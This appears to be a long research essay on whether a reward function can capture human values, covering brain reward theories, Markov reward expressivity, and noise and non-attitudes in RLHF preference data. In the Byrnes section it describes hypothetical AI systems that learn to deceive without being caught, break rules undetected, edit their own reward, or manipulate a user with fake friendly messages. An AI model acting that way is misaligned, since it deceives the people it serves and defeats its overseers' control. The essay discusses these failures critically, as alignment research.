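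Whether the signal counts depends on where the learner ends and its environment begins. Textbook diagrams show an agent receiving rewards from its environment. Barto argues that this agent should be thought of as the component of an animal that learns from reward, rather than the whole animal. The component that supplies its reward signals is in the same nervous system, so all reward signals arise inside the organism, even when a pat on the head or a kind word triggers them. Butlin says that, for Barto, reinforcement learning agents are homunculi (little people) inside our minds. Current from an electrode and a friend's company are equally rewarding to such an agent if both lead to the same signal.

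Butlin's definition offers some protection, because it assigns values to stimuli and not to the signals they cause. Barto similarly distinguishes rewards, which are objects or events, from reward signals, which the brain produces. But it is hard to say where in the chain of causes leading to the brain's signal the stimulus lies. Hungry animals will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value (Juechems and Summerfield). If the rewarding stimulus is a sweet taste, saccharin is a real reward and the system may supply it without limit. If the stimulus is nourishment, saccharin is not a real reward, but then the innate mechanism does not reliably detect what it supposedly values. Biology alone may not settle which description is right, and a system that maximised the girl's reward would treat her quite differently under each.

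People also deliberately act against their reward functions. Many refuse to try an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted, even though it would presumably be very rewarding. A commenter on *Human preferences as RL critic values* points out that his reward circuitry, isolated from the rest of his brain, would assign heroin a high reward, so it lacks information needed to learn his values. This is a serious omission in a target meant to capture what matters most to a person.

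### One reward function, several or none

The example of the girl has so far assumed that she has a single reward function that is hard to read, but Butlin also doubts that people have a single one. Neuroscientists widely accept that humans use several systems to learn values, and if these work from different reward functions, no single function belongs to the person as a whole. Barto also notes that one organism may contain many learning agents, each with its own reward signal. If the girl has several reward functions, a system that served her would need a rule for weighing them against each other, and her brain may not supply one.

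Juechems and Summerfield raise a more basic problem, which they call the reward paradox. Animals receive only sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and have to work out for themselves what these are worth. There are no points, as there are in a video game. One can reply that evolution built in the conversion from sensation to reward. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for needs such as hunger, but find it less convincing when someone turns down a burger because she is nervous before an exam or is a vegetarian.

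Their alternative begins with setpoints, which are the states that an animal tries to reach. Thermostats work this way with temperature, and bodies do so with food and water. Reward is then progress towards the setpoints. If d is the distance between a person's current state and her setpoints, the reward for a step is

$$R = d_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{after}}$$

Suppose the girl is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Her straight-line distance from the setpoint is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A drink that removes her thirst reduces the distance to 3, for a reward of 2. A meal that removes her hunger instead reduces it to 4, for a reward of only 1, so she should drink first. A second drink of the same size would take her 4 units past the water setpoint and back to a distance of 5, for a reward of −2, so the drink has no fixed reward value.

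Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea to goals that people acquire, such as professional status or becoming a lawyer. Some behaviour fits their account. One study found that New York taxi drivers tended to stop work after earning a certain amount, even on busy days. In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned the smaller of the two totals, so 2 lions and 6 elephants paid 2. Activity in one region at the front of the brain tracked how much each choice evened out the two numbers, regardless of how many animals the zoo held. But people collected both animals to earn money, and the researchers treat the result as preliminary.

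If reward is progress towards a setpoint, a high-reward life is an odd thing to aim for. With fixed setpoints, the rewards over a lifetime add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, because the changes in between cancel. A woman who is comfortable from birth to death scores zero, while one who is hungry for fifty years and gets enough to eat on her last day has a positive score. Discounting later rewards makes the hungry years count against her, but then hunger at twenty matters more than hunger at sixty. It would make more sense for an AI system to keep people close to their setpoints, and Juechems and Summerfield suggest that balance among all of one's goals is roughly what people call well-being. But the system's target would then be a state, and reward would only indicate movement towards it. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* adds that happiness after an improvement soon fades,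 which also makes it hard to understand people as maximisers of a fixed reward function.

This theory also has gaps. Animals keep eating after experimenters put food directly into their stomachs, and Juechems and Summerfield concede that liking alone drives some behaviour. They also do not know where people's goals come from. If people choose goals for the reward they expect, and reward is progress towards a goal, the explanation is circular. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) calls the difficulty of explaining goals the "homungoalus" problem.

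De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, thinks the problem arises because reward is supposed to be both a simple innate signal that drives learning and what a person ultimately tries to get. If reward is only the innate signal, science and love become ways of triggering it, and the best possible life consists of pressing a button that does the same. If reward is instead the achievement of acquired goals, we have to explain how people acquire those goals without already aiming at something.

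He proposes that reward signals are evidence the mind uses to estimate what he calls basic value, the quantity it is trying to maximise. Light on the retina similarly helps a person judge how far away a tree is, but the judgement is about the tree, not the retina. On this view, a reward signal produced by an electrode is like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its cause. People can also correct their estimates by reasoning, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories.

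De Font-Reaulx's proposal answers the worry about electrodes, but it no longer gives developers a target they can read from the brain. He acknowledges that learning goes wrong if the signals are systematically misleading, for example if basic value lies in healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. Basic value also need not correspond to anything real. He imagines a man, Kurt, who optimises for holiness. That goal would explain Kurt's behaviour even if nothing in the world is holy, but in that case a system built to maximise his basic value would have nothing to produce.

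### Giving an AI human-like rewards

All these objections concern a system whose goal is to maximise the reward in somebody's brain. Developers could instead use the brain's reward function as a model for the AI's own. Such a system would learn its values from its own reward signals, as people do, rather than try to increase the girl's. Some of its signals might respond to her being happy. Butlin's test was not made for this case, where the important question is how the system would come to treat people.

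Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, thinks the human example gives some hope. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* calls for research into which reward functions, if any, would produce capable AI systems that do not ruthlessly seek power. Byrnes thinks the human brain also learns by reinforcement from a reward function, yet many people care about others for their own sake. Human social instincts therefore seem to show that such reward functions are possible.

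His companion post, *Reward Function Design*, tries to identify what the human reward function has that most artificial ones lack. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Under such a function, punishing an AI for lying is indistinguishable from punishing it for being caught, and he expects a capable system to learn to avoid getting caught. Human social rewards, he argues, also depend on what a person is thinking. For example, a woman who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment feels good, though nothing outside her has changed.

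Byrnes describes two such rewards. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering, even when she is far away. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to imagine that one's friends or idols would admire what one is doing. People can give themselves small doses of it all day, and Byrnes thinks this is part of what we call pride. It could also explain why many people behave decently when nobody is watching.

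Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how thoughts could trigger an innate reward. Genes can build a detector for a big spider in view, but not for the knowledge that one is hiding nearby. If only the sight of the spider were unpleasant, a person would feel better after closing her eyes and would soon learn that hidden spiders are fine. Byrnes suggests that the brain generalises before it issues the reward signal, so the thought of the spider is unpleasant because it resembles the sight of one. The same mechanism could make it painful to think about an absent friend's suffering.

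To show the effect, he imagines an all-powerful being that offers him worse and worse bargains. By the tenth day, the offer is a small bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens. He refuses, even though no one would ever find out. He argues that an AI with a behaviorist reward function would learn from similar offers that it gets more reward by breaking the rules undetected.

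If Byrnes's hypothesis about the brain is right, it also weakens Butlin's case for optimism. Butlin supposed that high social reward would require real friends, but a reward that depends on believing a friend is happy can come from a false belief. A system maximising the girl's reward could send her cheerful messages from a friend who does not exist.

Human instincts are also a flawed model for AI because they produce cruelty as well as kindness. Byrnes links Sympathy Reward to spite and dehumanisation, and Approval Reward to the pursuit of status. One of his examples is a man who mocks a stranger's skinny jeans because his friends prefer baggy ones. Copying the innate reward function may not be enough to produce even the good side of human behaviour. *Value Internalization* (2024) argues that learning must substantially shape what people find rewarding, so a system with human-like drives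 might also need something like a human upbringing.

The existence proof also covers a limited range of conditions. A commenter on Byrnes's post *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* notes that safeguards against exploiting a reward can hold in most situations a learner has met but fail in more extreme ones. Few people get the chance to deceive millions or redesign their own brains, so most people's decency is weak evidence of how a system that could do both would behave.

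Even people with modest powers sometimes interfere with their own rewards. Byrnes gives the example of alcoholics who take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant, so that their rewards match what they have decided they want. The drinker would see this as a success, but a programmer who had carefully chosen an AI's reward function would be alarmed if the AI edited it to suit its own learned values, even if the original was an exact copy of a kind person's. Byrnes says he does not have all the answers and offers his ideas as a starting point for other researchers.

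## Whether one number can represent what a person values

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical target, whether the target is a person's well-being, her moral values or whatever her brain innately finds rewarding. In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. This sum is the total reward over time, averaged over what might happen.

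If Sutton is right, some reward function, however complicated, represents a person's values, and developers only have to find it. Otherwise, the person may care about things that no reward function could represent, however much feedback she gave.

### When preferences fit on a scale

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves what must be true of a person's goals for Sutton's claim to hold, but neither confirms nor rejects the claim itself. It treats goals as preferences between histories (sequences of events) and between gambles on histories. Four of its conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s as a foundation for expected utility theory.

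Suppose a woman could become a teacher, a carpenter or a call-centre worker. Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, she either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Transitivity rules out circular preferences, so if she prefers teaching to carpentry and carpentry to the call centre, she must also prefer teaching to the call centre.

Independence concerns gambles, such as a choice between two coins. Heads on the first makes her a teacher, heads on the second makes her a carpenter, and tails on either sends her to the call centre. If she prefers teaching to carpentry, independence requires her to prefer the first coin, even if both coins are biased to the same degree. Continuity requires that some gamble between her best and worst options be exactly as good to her as the middle one.

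These gambles produce the numbers. If the call centre gets 0 and teaching gets 1, and she is indifferent between carpentry for certain and a 70% chance of teaching with a 30% chance of the call centre, then carpentry gets 0.7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets all four conditions has such a scale and prefers whichever gamble has the higher average value on it. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is for a reward model's scores, but here the unit is arbitrary too. Evaluators' comparisons for RLHF do not normally involve gambles, so a reward model's scale has to come from how often people choose each answer.

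Independence has attracted a lot of criticism. The economist Maurice Allais found a case in which many people violate it. They choose £1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also choose a 10% chance of £5 million over an 11% chance of £1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of £1 million removed from both options, which under independence should not change anyone's preference. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) note in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the condition therefore excludes some cautious goals.

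Bowling and colleagues answer evidence of human irrationality by separating goals from behaviour, since people can pursue a consistent goal badly. This is a good defence when someone sees her two choices in the Allais paradox side by side and agrees that she made a mistake, but some people stand by both choices.

The four conditions give a value to each complete history, whereas reinforcement learning hands out reward one step at a time. The reward for a step could be the amount by which it raises the value of the history so far, but calculating that may require a record of everything that has happened. In practice, developers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. To guarantee that one exists, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, about time. If the same event t comes before either of two futures, A and B, then

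$$u(t \text{ then } A) - u(t \text{ then } B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

Here u is the value of a history, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the event t but not on the futures that follow it. An event can therefore shrink the difference in value between two futures, but it cannot reverse which one is better.

Many ordinary preferences break this condition. Someone may prefer a week in the mountains to a week at the beach, but prefer the beach if she has just spent a week in the mountains. Wanting a change is not irrational, but no γ between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference in this way. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent a person's goals if and only if her preferences meet all five conditions.

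### Rules that link one decision to another

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a list of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of events. For each kind, it proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. One example is always moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

A rule about equal treatment shows why. An AI system decides on loans at a bank's north and south branches, which receive equal numbers of applications from customers with the same finances. At each branch, it can lend (L) or refuse (R). The bank accepts either decision as long as it is the same at both branches. So the bank permits LL and RR, with the north branch's decision written first, and forbids LR and RL.

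A Markov reward consists here of four numbers, one for each decision at each branch. Call them n_L, n_R, s_L and s_R. Because the system visits both branches equally often, the value of a policy is proportional to the sum of its two rewards, and

$$LL + RR = (n_L + s_L) + (n_R + s_R) = (n_L + s_R) + (n_R + s_L) = LR + RL$$

If both permitted policies had higher values than both forbidden ones, the left-hand side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. For example, a reward of 1 for every loan gives LL a value of 2, RR a value of 0 and each unfair policy a value of 1, which is more than the value of RR, a policy the bank permits. Abel and colleagues prove the same result for the opposite case, in which the system must act differently in the two states.

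The bank could get equal treatment by giving up its neutrality. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward can always single out one fixed policy by paying +1 for each action that matches it and −1 for every other action. The bank could choose LL this way, but it would have to penalise RR, which it does not object to. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a reward also has to rank the other policies correctly, because training in a complex environment often fails to find the best one.

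Abel and colleagues tested how often the problem arises in small artificial worlds, most of them with four states and three actions. They drew 200 random lists of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, a Markov reward could express only some of the lists, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Human goals are not random lists, so the experiment does not show how many human goals a Markov reward could not express.

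The obvious reply is to let the reward depend on the past. If the two branches take turns, the bank can give a reward of 1 whenever a decision matches the previous one. LL and RR then receive 1 every time, while LR and RL receive nothing. A reward that depends on the past also helps represent the preference of the woman who wants a change from the mountains.

The drawback is that the learner now has to learn what to do in more situations, because "north branch after a loan" and "north branch after a refusal" count as different states. If the rule depended on the last 20 decisions, each state would split into 2^20, or 1,048,576, states. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that adds the necessary memory automatically, but somebody first has to write the rule in a formal logic.

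A chatbot's reward model already has some memory, because it scores an answer together with the prompt. It can therefore reward consistency within a conversation. But the standard procedure scores each user's conversation separately, so the model cannot reward an assistant for treating two users alike.

Skalse and Abate describe another kind of rule, such as one requiring that a system always be *able* to return to where it started, even if it never does. A developer who knows a building could list the rooms with no way back and penalise the system for entering them. But the list would be wrong in the next building, and Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward function expresses such a rule in every environment. People care about possibilities in this way when they want to be free to leave a job they intend to keep.

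*The Reward Hypothesis is False* treats examples like these as a disproof of Sutton's claim. That is fair if "reward" means a Markov reward. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the equal-treatment rule is no longer a counterexample, and the dispute is about how much memory a developer can practically provide.

### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Memory does not help with completeness. Suppose the woman has thought hard about teaching and carpentry and prefers neither. If her preferences are complete, she must be exactly indifferent between the two.

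The philosopher Ruth Chang is known for arguing that two options need not be equally good when a person prefers neither. For example, a woman might have no preference between a teaching job and a carpentry job, and still have none if the teaching job paid £500 a year more, even though she would prefer the higher salary to the old one. If the original jobs had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made her prefer it. So teaching was neither better than carpentry, nor worse, nor equal to it. Chang calls such options "on a par", while others call them incomparable. In either case, no single number for each job can reproduce the woman's preferences.

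One objection is that carpentry might be slightly better than she realises, and that an extra £500 a year is too little to make up the difference. The jobs would then have exact values that she cannot report. This is harder to believe about a cup of tea and a cup of coffee when she has tasted both and only wants to say which she likes more. Another objection is that "better" is vague, as "tall" is, so it is indeterminate which job is better. In that case, there would still be no exact number for a developer to find.

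Asking her to choose anyway does not reveal a hidden ranking. Suppose she makes each choice many times. She splits evenly between teaching and carpentry, and still does when the teaching job pays more, but she picks the better-paid teaching job over the original nine times in ten. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the even splits imply that all three jobs have the same score, but the nine-in-ten result implies that the two teaching jobs' scores differ by 2.20.

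No set of scores fits all the comparisons exactly, so training finds the closest fit. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best scores are 0.58 for better-paid teaching, 0 for carpentry and −0.58 for teaching at the old salary. The model then predicts that she picks better-paid teaching over carpentry 64% of the time, though she has shown no such preference. If those two options start with equal odds, full training with β = 0.1 would turn this slight predicted preference into a ratio of more than 300 to 1.

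Developers can reduce the damage by letting people decline to choose. Christiano and colleagues let evaluators mark two clips as incomparable and left those pairs out of the training data. However, the reward model still gives both clips a score, based on what it has learned from other pairs.

### One reward or several

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton propose that maximising reward is sufficient to produce most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept this for some abilities, such as imitation. But they object to the assumption that the reward should be a single number, and want AI systems to receive a list of numbers, one for each objective.

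The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues suggest that a kitchen robot might maximise its user's healthy eating, her positive feedback or some measure of her endorphins. The robot might become a skilled cook by maximising any of the three, so their hypothesis, even if true, does not show that any of these numbers represents what the user values.

Silver and colleagues say that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums exclude some sensible compromises. For example, a man who has written a bad poem might get one of three replies. The first scores 10 for honesty and 0 for kindness, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 and 4. Somebody who did not want either value to fall too low would pick the third. But a weighted sum would never pick it, because with weights of w and 1 − w the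 third reply always totals 4, while the better of the other two totals at least 5.

A single number that is not a weighted sum can still pick the third reply. For example, scoring each reply by the lower of its two marks gives 0, 0 and 4. This stops working when marks accumulate over many steps and the aim is to raise the lower of the two totals, because the best next reply then depends on which total is lower so far. Skalse and Abate prove that if a Markov reward can rank policies by several such totals, a weighted sum of the totals can produce the same ranking, so a Markov reward cannot express this aim except in trivial cases.

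Strict priorities are a problem for a different reason. Suppose someone puts honesty first and uses kindness only to break ties. If each is scored in whole marks from 0 to 10, the formula 11 × honesty + kindness gives exactly her ranking. But the formula can fail when there is risk. A 5% chance of losing one honesty mark lowers the expected score by 11 × 0.05 = 0.55, so one extra kindness mark outweighs it, a trade which she would not accept. A larger weight on honesty only moves the problem to smaller risks, and no finite weight removes it, because her preferences violate continuity. Perhaps nobody's priorities are this strict, since anyone who speaks runs some small risk of saying something false.

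Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that no single signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. But this difference in urgency doesn't rule out a single signal. Juechems and Summerfield combine hunger and thirst into one number, the distance from a setpoint, and a similar measure could give pain more weight when it is urgent.

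Vamplew and colleagues' best argument is that a system that has kept separate scores for honesty and kindness can adapt quickly when its user says she wants more bluntness. A system that has received only a combined score can't separate the contribution of each value. They also point out that a single reward is a list with one entry, so methods built for lists are more general. But to choose a reply, the system still needs a rule for weighing one score against another, and a consistent rule may amount to a single number.

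### Are the weights arbitrary?

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that there is no right rule to find. He draws on the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. A reward function has to rank every outcome. If Berlin is right, Spizzirri says, any such ranking must use arbitrary weights, change with the context or leave out some of what people value. His example is a content moderator who must balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. He argues that more data would not reveal the correct weights for these values because no correct weights exist.

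He does not think separate scores solve this, since the system must eventually act. It must then use a hidden weighting or choose arbitrarily, unless it asks a person every time, which he considers impractical. Written principles have the same problem. An instruction to be helpful and harmless does not specify which value should take priority when the two conflict.

However, even if no weights are correct, it doesn't follow that they are arbitrary. Suppose the woman's jobs differ in security and creativity. Teaching scores 8 for security and 4 for creativity, carpentry scores 4 and 8, and the call centre scores 3 and 2. Perhaps no exact weight for security is correct, but anything from 40% to 60% is reasonable.

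| Option | Total if security counts 40% | Total if security counts 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Teaching with security raised to 8.5 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Carpentry | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Call centre | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Every reasonable weight puts the call centre last, so ranking it last is not arbitrary. Some reasonable weights favour teaching and others favour carpentry, and this is still true after the small improvement, as Chang's argument requires. A range of weights can therefore represent a hard choice that a single weight would hide.

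Within the range, Spizzirri is right that the person's values do not settle which job is better. But neither job is then a mistake by her own standards, so a system that picks one does not misrepresent her as it would by recommending the call centre. The harm comes from treating an arbitrary choice as if her values had determined it. If a developer sets the weight at 55%, teaching scores 6.2 and carpentry 5.8, and a system that optimises strongly on that small gap could advise everyone with her values to teach.

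A system could avoid this by acting alone only when every reasonable weighting favors the same option, and otherwise describing the options and leaving the choice to her. This would address Spizzirri's practical objection, because the system would not have to consult her about everything. He objects to specifications that nobody revises once a system is running but accepts fixed ones for bounded tools under outside supervision, so his claim is narrower than the claim that values cannot be numbers.

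Someone still has to decide that the reasonable range is 40% to 60% rather than 30% to 70%. Spizzirri can repeat his objection to that choice, and he would add that a system's effects on the world may change what "security" means. His objection to the choice is weaker against a range than against a single weight, because moving the ends of the range a little changes only the verdicts on options that were already close.

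## Noise, inconsistency and opinions formed by the question

Developers have to learn a person's values from people's answers, whether they represent those values with a single weight or a range. People misread questions, are swayed by confident writing and give opinions they do not have. More data fixes only some of these faults.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A is short and correct. Answer B is long, confident and slightly wrong. If they read carefully, 90% of evaluators would prefer A and 10% would prefer B. But they get tired and click the wrong button 20% of the time, whichever answer they prefer. A's share of the votes is then

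$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

A still wins, but under the Bradley–Terry formula its lead in reward falls from ln 9, or 2.20, to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05.

This is random error, which does not lean towards either answer. It cannot reverse a majority as long as people click the wrong button less than half the time, and more votes make the estimate more precise. The standard error of A's share is 4.4 percentage points with 100 votes and 0.44 with 10,000. A developer who knows how often people click the wrong button can recover the original 90%, because (0.74 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.9. Christiano and colleagues make this kind of correction when they assume that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time.

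Uncorrected random error still distorts rewards somewhat, because it shrinks large gaps more than small ones. Suppose 99% of evaluators would reject a dangerous answer on a careful reading. The true reward gap is ln 99, or 4.60, about twice the true gap for the rice question. With the same slips, 79.4% reject it and the gap is 1.35, only 29% larger than the 1.05 for the rice question. The reward model still ranks the answers correctly, but it treats a near-unanimous objection much like an ordinary one.

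Systematic error shifts votes in one direction. Suppose nobody clicks the wrong button, but half of the people who would have preferred A choose B because it is longer and sounds more certain. A now gets 45% of the votes, and its reward falls to 0.20 below B's. Collecting another 10,000 votes makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

Adding evaluators does not help much if they make the same mistakes. Suppose five people vote on each comparison and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 5.8% of the time. If they are all wrong on the same comparisons, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as one person.

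Agreement between evaluators can therefore be misleading. In this example, two people with independent errors agree 68% of the time, while two people with identical errors always agree. The 72.6% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors would be consistent with each contractor erring independently about 16% of the time, but also with contractors who made no errors and wanted different things.

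Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, write the feedback from evaluator m as

$$r_m = R^* + b_m + \varepsilon_m$$

where R* is the true reward, b is the evaluator's systematic bias and ε is random noise. Averaging over many evaluators removes the noise, and it removes the biases too if they point in different directions. If most evaluators share a bias that makes a worse action look best, a system that learns from their feedback will settle on that action. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that its losses, measured in true reward, then keep growing in proportion to time. The result follows almost directly from the set-up.

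### Answers from people with no opinion

So far we have assumed that each evaluator has a real preference, which her answer might misreport. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers should check this assumption before deciding how to combine evaluators' answers. They draw on about sixty years of research on surveys and decision-making.

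In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions on different occasions. On several issues the correlation was low, and many people's answers looked almost random. Converse concluded that these people had no stable opinion for the survey to measure. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option greatly changes the pattern of answers.

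Non-attitudes are hard to spot in a vote count. Suppose 60% of evaluators have an opinion about the rice answers, and nine in ten of those prefer A, while the other 40% guess. A's share is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, the same as when everyone had an opinion but mistakenly picked the other answer 20% of the time. A developer who sees only the 74% cannot tell these cases apart, or rule out that 26% of people read both answers carefully and preferred B.

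Guesses that split evenly only weaken the signal. But someone with no opinion has little reason to resist a superficial cue, so non-attitudes can turn into systematic error. If all the guessers pick the longer answer, A's share falls to 54% and its lead in reward to 0.16.

### Preferences built while answering

Other people have views but haven't settled on a ranking. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Such a preference may be sincere and still depend on how someone asks the question.

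Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found an example in 1971, using gambles. People often chose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the gamble they had rejected. Choosing and pricing are both ways of asking which gamble is better, but they produced opposite rankings. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

Wording has similar effects. In research on framing by Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and others, people responded differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. John Zaller, who studied political opinion, proposed that people hold a mixture of considerations on a topic and sample from it when asked, so a question that brings different considerations to mind will get a different answer.

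None of this has to be a mistake like clicking the wrong button. A patient who accepts an operation under one description and refuses it under the other may have no hidden preference that one of her answers misreports. She might decide after seeing both descriptions together. If she still wavers, a developer who wants a single number has to choose a wording, and that choice helps determine her preference.

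These findings come mostly from surveys and gambles, and comparing two concrete chatbot answers may be easier. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many such comparisons probably reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. They expect preferences to be less stable when evaluators judge political neutrality, emotional support or harm, which are also the cases where developers most need to know people's values.

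### Two datasets that allow a check

A developer can test whether a preference is stable by asking the same person twice. Most datasets used for RLHF don't allow this, because evaluators rarely see the same answer again. Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets that at least partly allow it.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. After sending an opening message, each participant saw up to four answers and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that participants would not anchor on their earlier scores. Participants then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest.

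Kirk and colleagues preferred ratings to simple comparisons partly because ratings show how strongly someone prefers an answer. Researchers can also turn ratings into rankings, but cannot do the reverse. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that using a slider takes more thought and adds some noise to each person's scores. Preference reversals also suggest that people might have ranked the same answers differently if they had compared them directly.

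The participants also rated in a survey how much qualities such as factual accuracy or creativity mattered to them. After each conversation, they rated how much the same qualities had influenced their choice of model. The two sets of ratings correlated only weakly. This would be expected if people construct their preferences in context, although Kirk and colleagues note that the conversations, the models or the task design could also explain it.

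For the other dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and one about trafficking children marked the top. They had a language model write versions of thousands of requests at eleven levels of harm, then selected mostly borderline ones, aiming to take 64% from the three middle levels.

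PluriHarms contains 15,000 ratings. Features of the requests explained 27% of the variation in these ratings, and people gave higher scores to immediate dangers such as harm to children. Evaluators' own traits, such as education and experience of online abuse, explained 2% by themselves and 7% when the analysis allowed traits to interact. Li and colleagues note that their design limits how much traits could explain, because most of the variation is between requests.

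### How often people contradict themselves

To find near-repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model that converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then measured the similarity between texts that the same person had rated, with 1 being a perfect match. They kept pairs above 0.9 for PRISM and above 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same request twice. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores were at least 15 points apart.

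By this standard, people were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs one counts. In a robustness check in the same paper, which used the same threshold on 43,933 pairs, the figure was 54.9%.

The PluriHarms figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. The 673 pairs of scores come from only seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judge that four of these differ in substance. In one pair, one request is about how a school records pupils' grades and the other is about what personal details the school keeps. People rated them 28 and 51 on average. That seems a reasonable distinction, but anyone who scored them 15 points apart counts towards the 35.7%.

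The remaining three pairs are a better test, because both requests ask for essentially the same thing.

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

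Over a fifth of people gave very different ratings to the two requests about the app, but the averages were almost equal because these inconsistencies mostly cancelled, as random errors do. The reactor requests are more worrying because the average shifted by 15 points. One asked for steps to override the boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the other for a plan to raise power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One person rated the first 100 and the second 0. If the wording causes a shift like this, adding more evaluators would not remove it.

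A sceptic could reply that the wording carries information. "Ignoring alarms" may suggest recklessness, while a plan to maximise power could come from a careless engineer. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that one could treat any difference in wording as meaningful, and a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. They also surveyed 15 people, who rated two reworded pairs. Average ratings changed significantly for one pair but not the other, which is too little evidence to settle the matter.

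### Forty-four changes of mind

PRISM allows a stricter test, since some participants rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the scores differed by 15 points or more, with an average difference of 35 points. They read each case and judged what had probably caused the difference.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes. One person typed "Hello" and rated the model's offer to help 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers could not think of any preference about a routine greeting that would produce such scores.

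Another 14 were constructed preferences. One participant asked whether Kanye West was a good role model and scored the model's neutral reply 87 one time and 54 the other. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and perhaps a different thought came to mind each time. Four cases looked like mistakes in the rating itself. In one, the model just repeated the question, and the participant gave it scores of 47 and 1. The researchers judged only one case to be a real but unsettled opinion, about whether an AI should agree with a political statement.

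These proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. The categories also rest on their judgement. They classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but this partly reflects their own rules, which used the type of content to help identify non-attitudes. They acknowledge that a complete lack of opinion and a very unstable one can produce the same scores.

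The greeting's score of 10 has other possible explanations. PRISM participants rated answers side by side, so the same "Hi there!" may have looked better or worse depending on the other answers on the screen. The person may also have moved the slider carelessly because little was at stake. Either way, the score is poor training data, but it doesn't show that the person has no opinions about important things.

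### Removing the inconsistent evaluators

If inconsistent people differed from others only by chance, leaving them out would change little. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this with the harm ratings in PluriHarms. They sorted the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within a theme}}{\text{variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings}}$$

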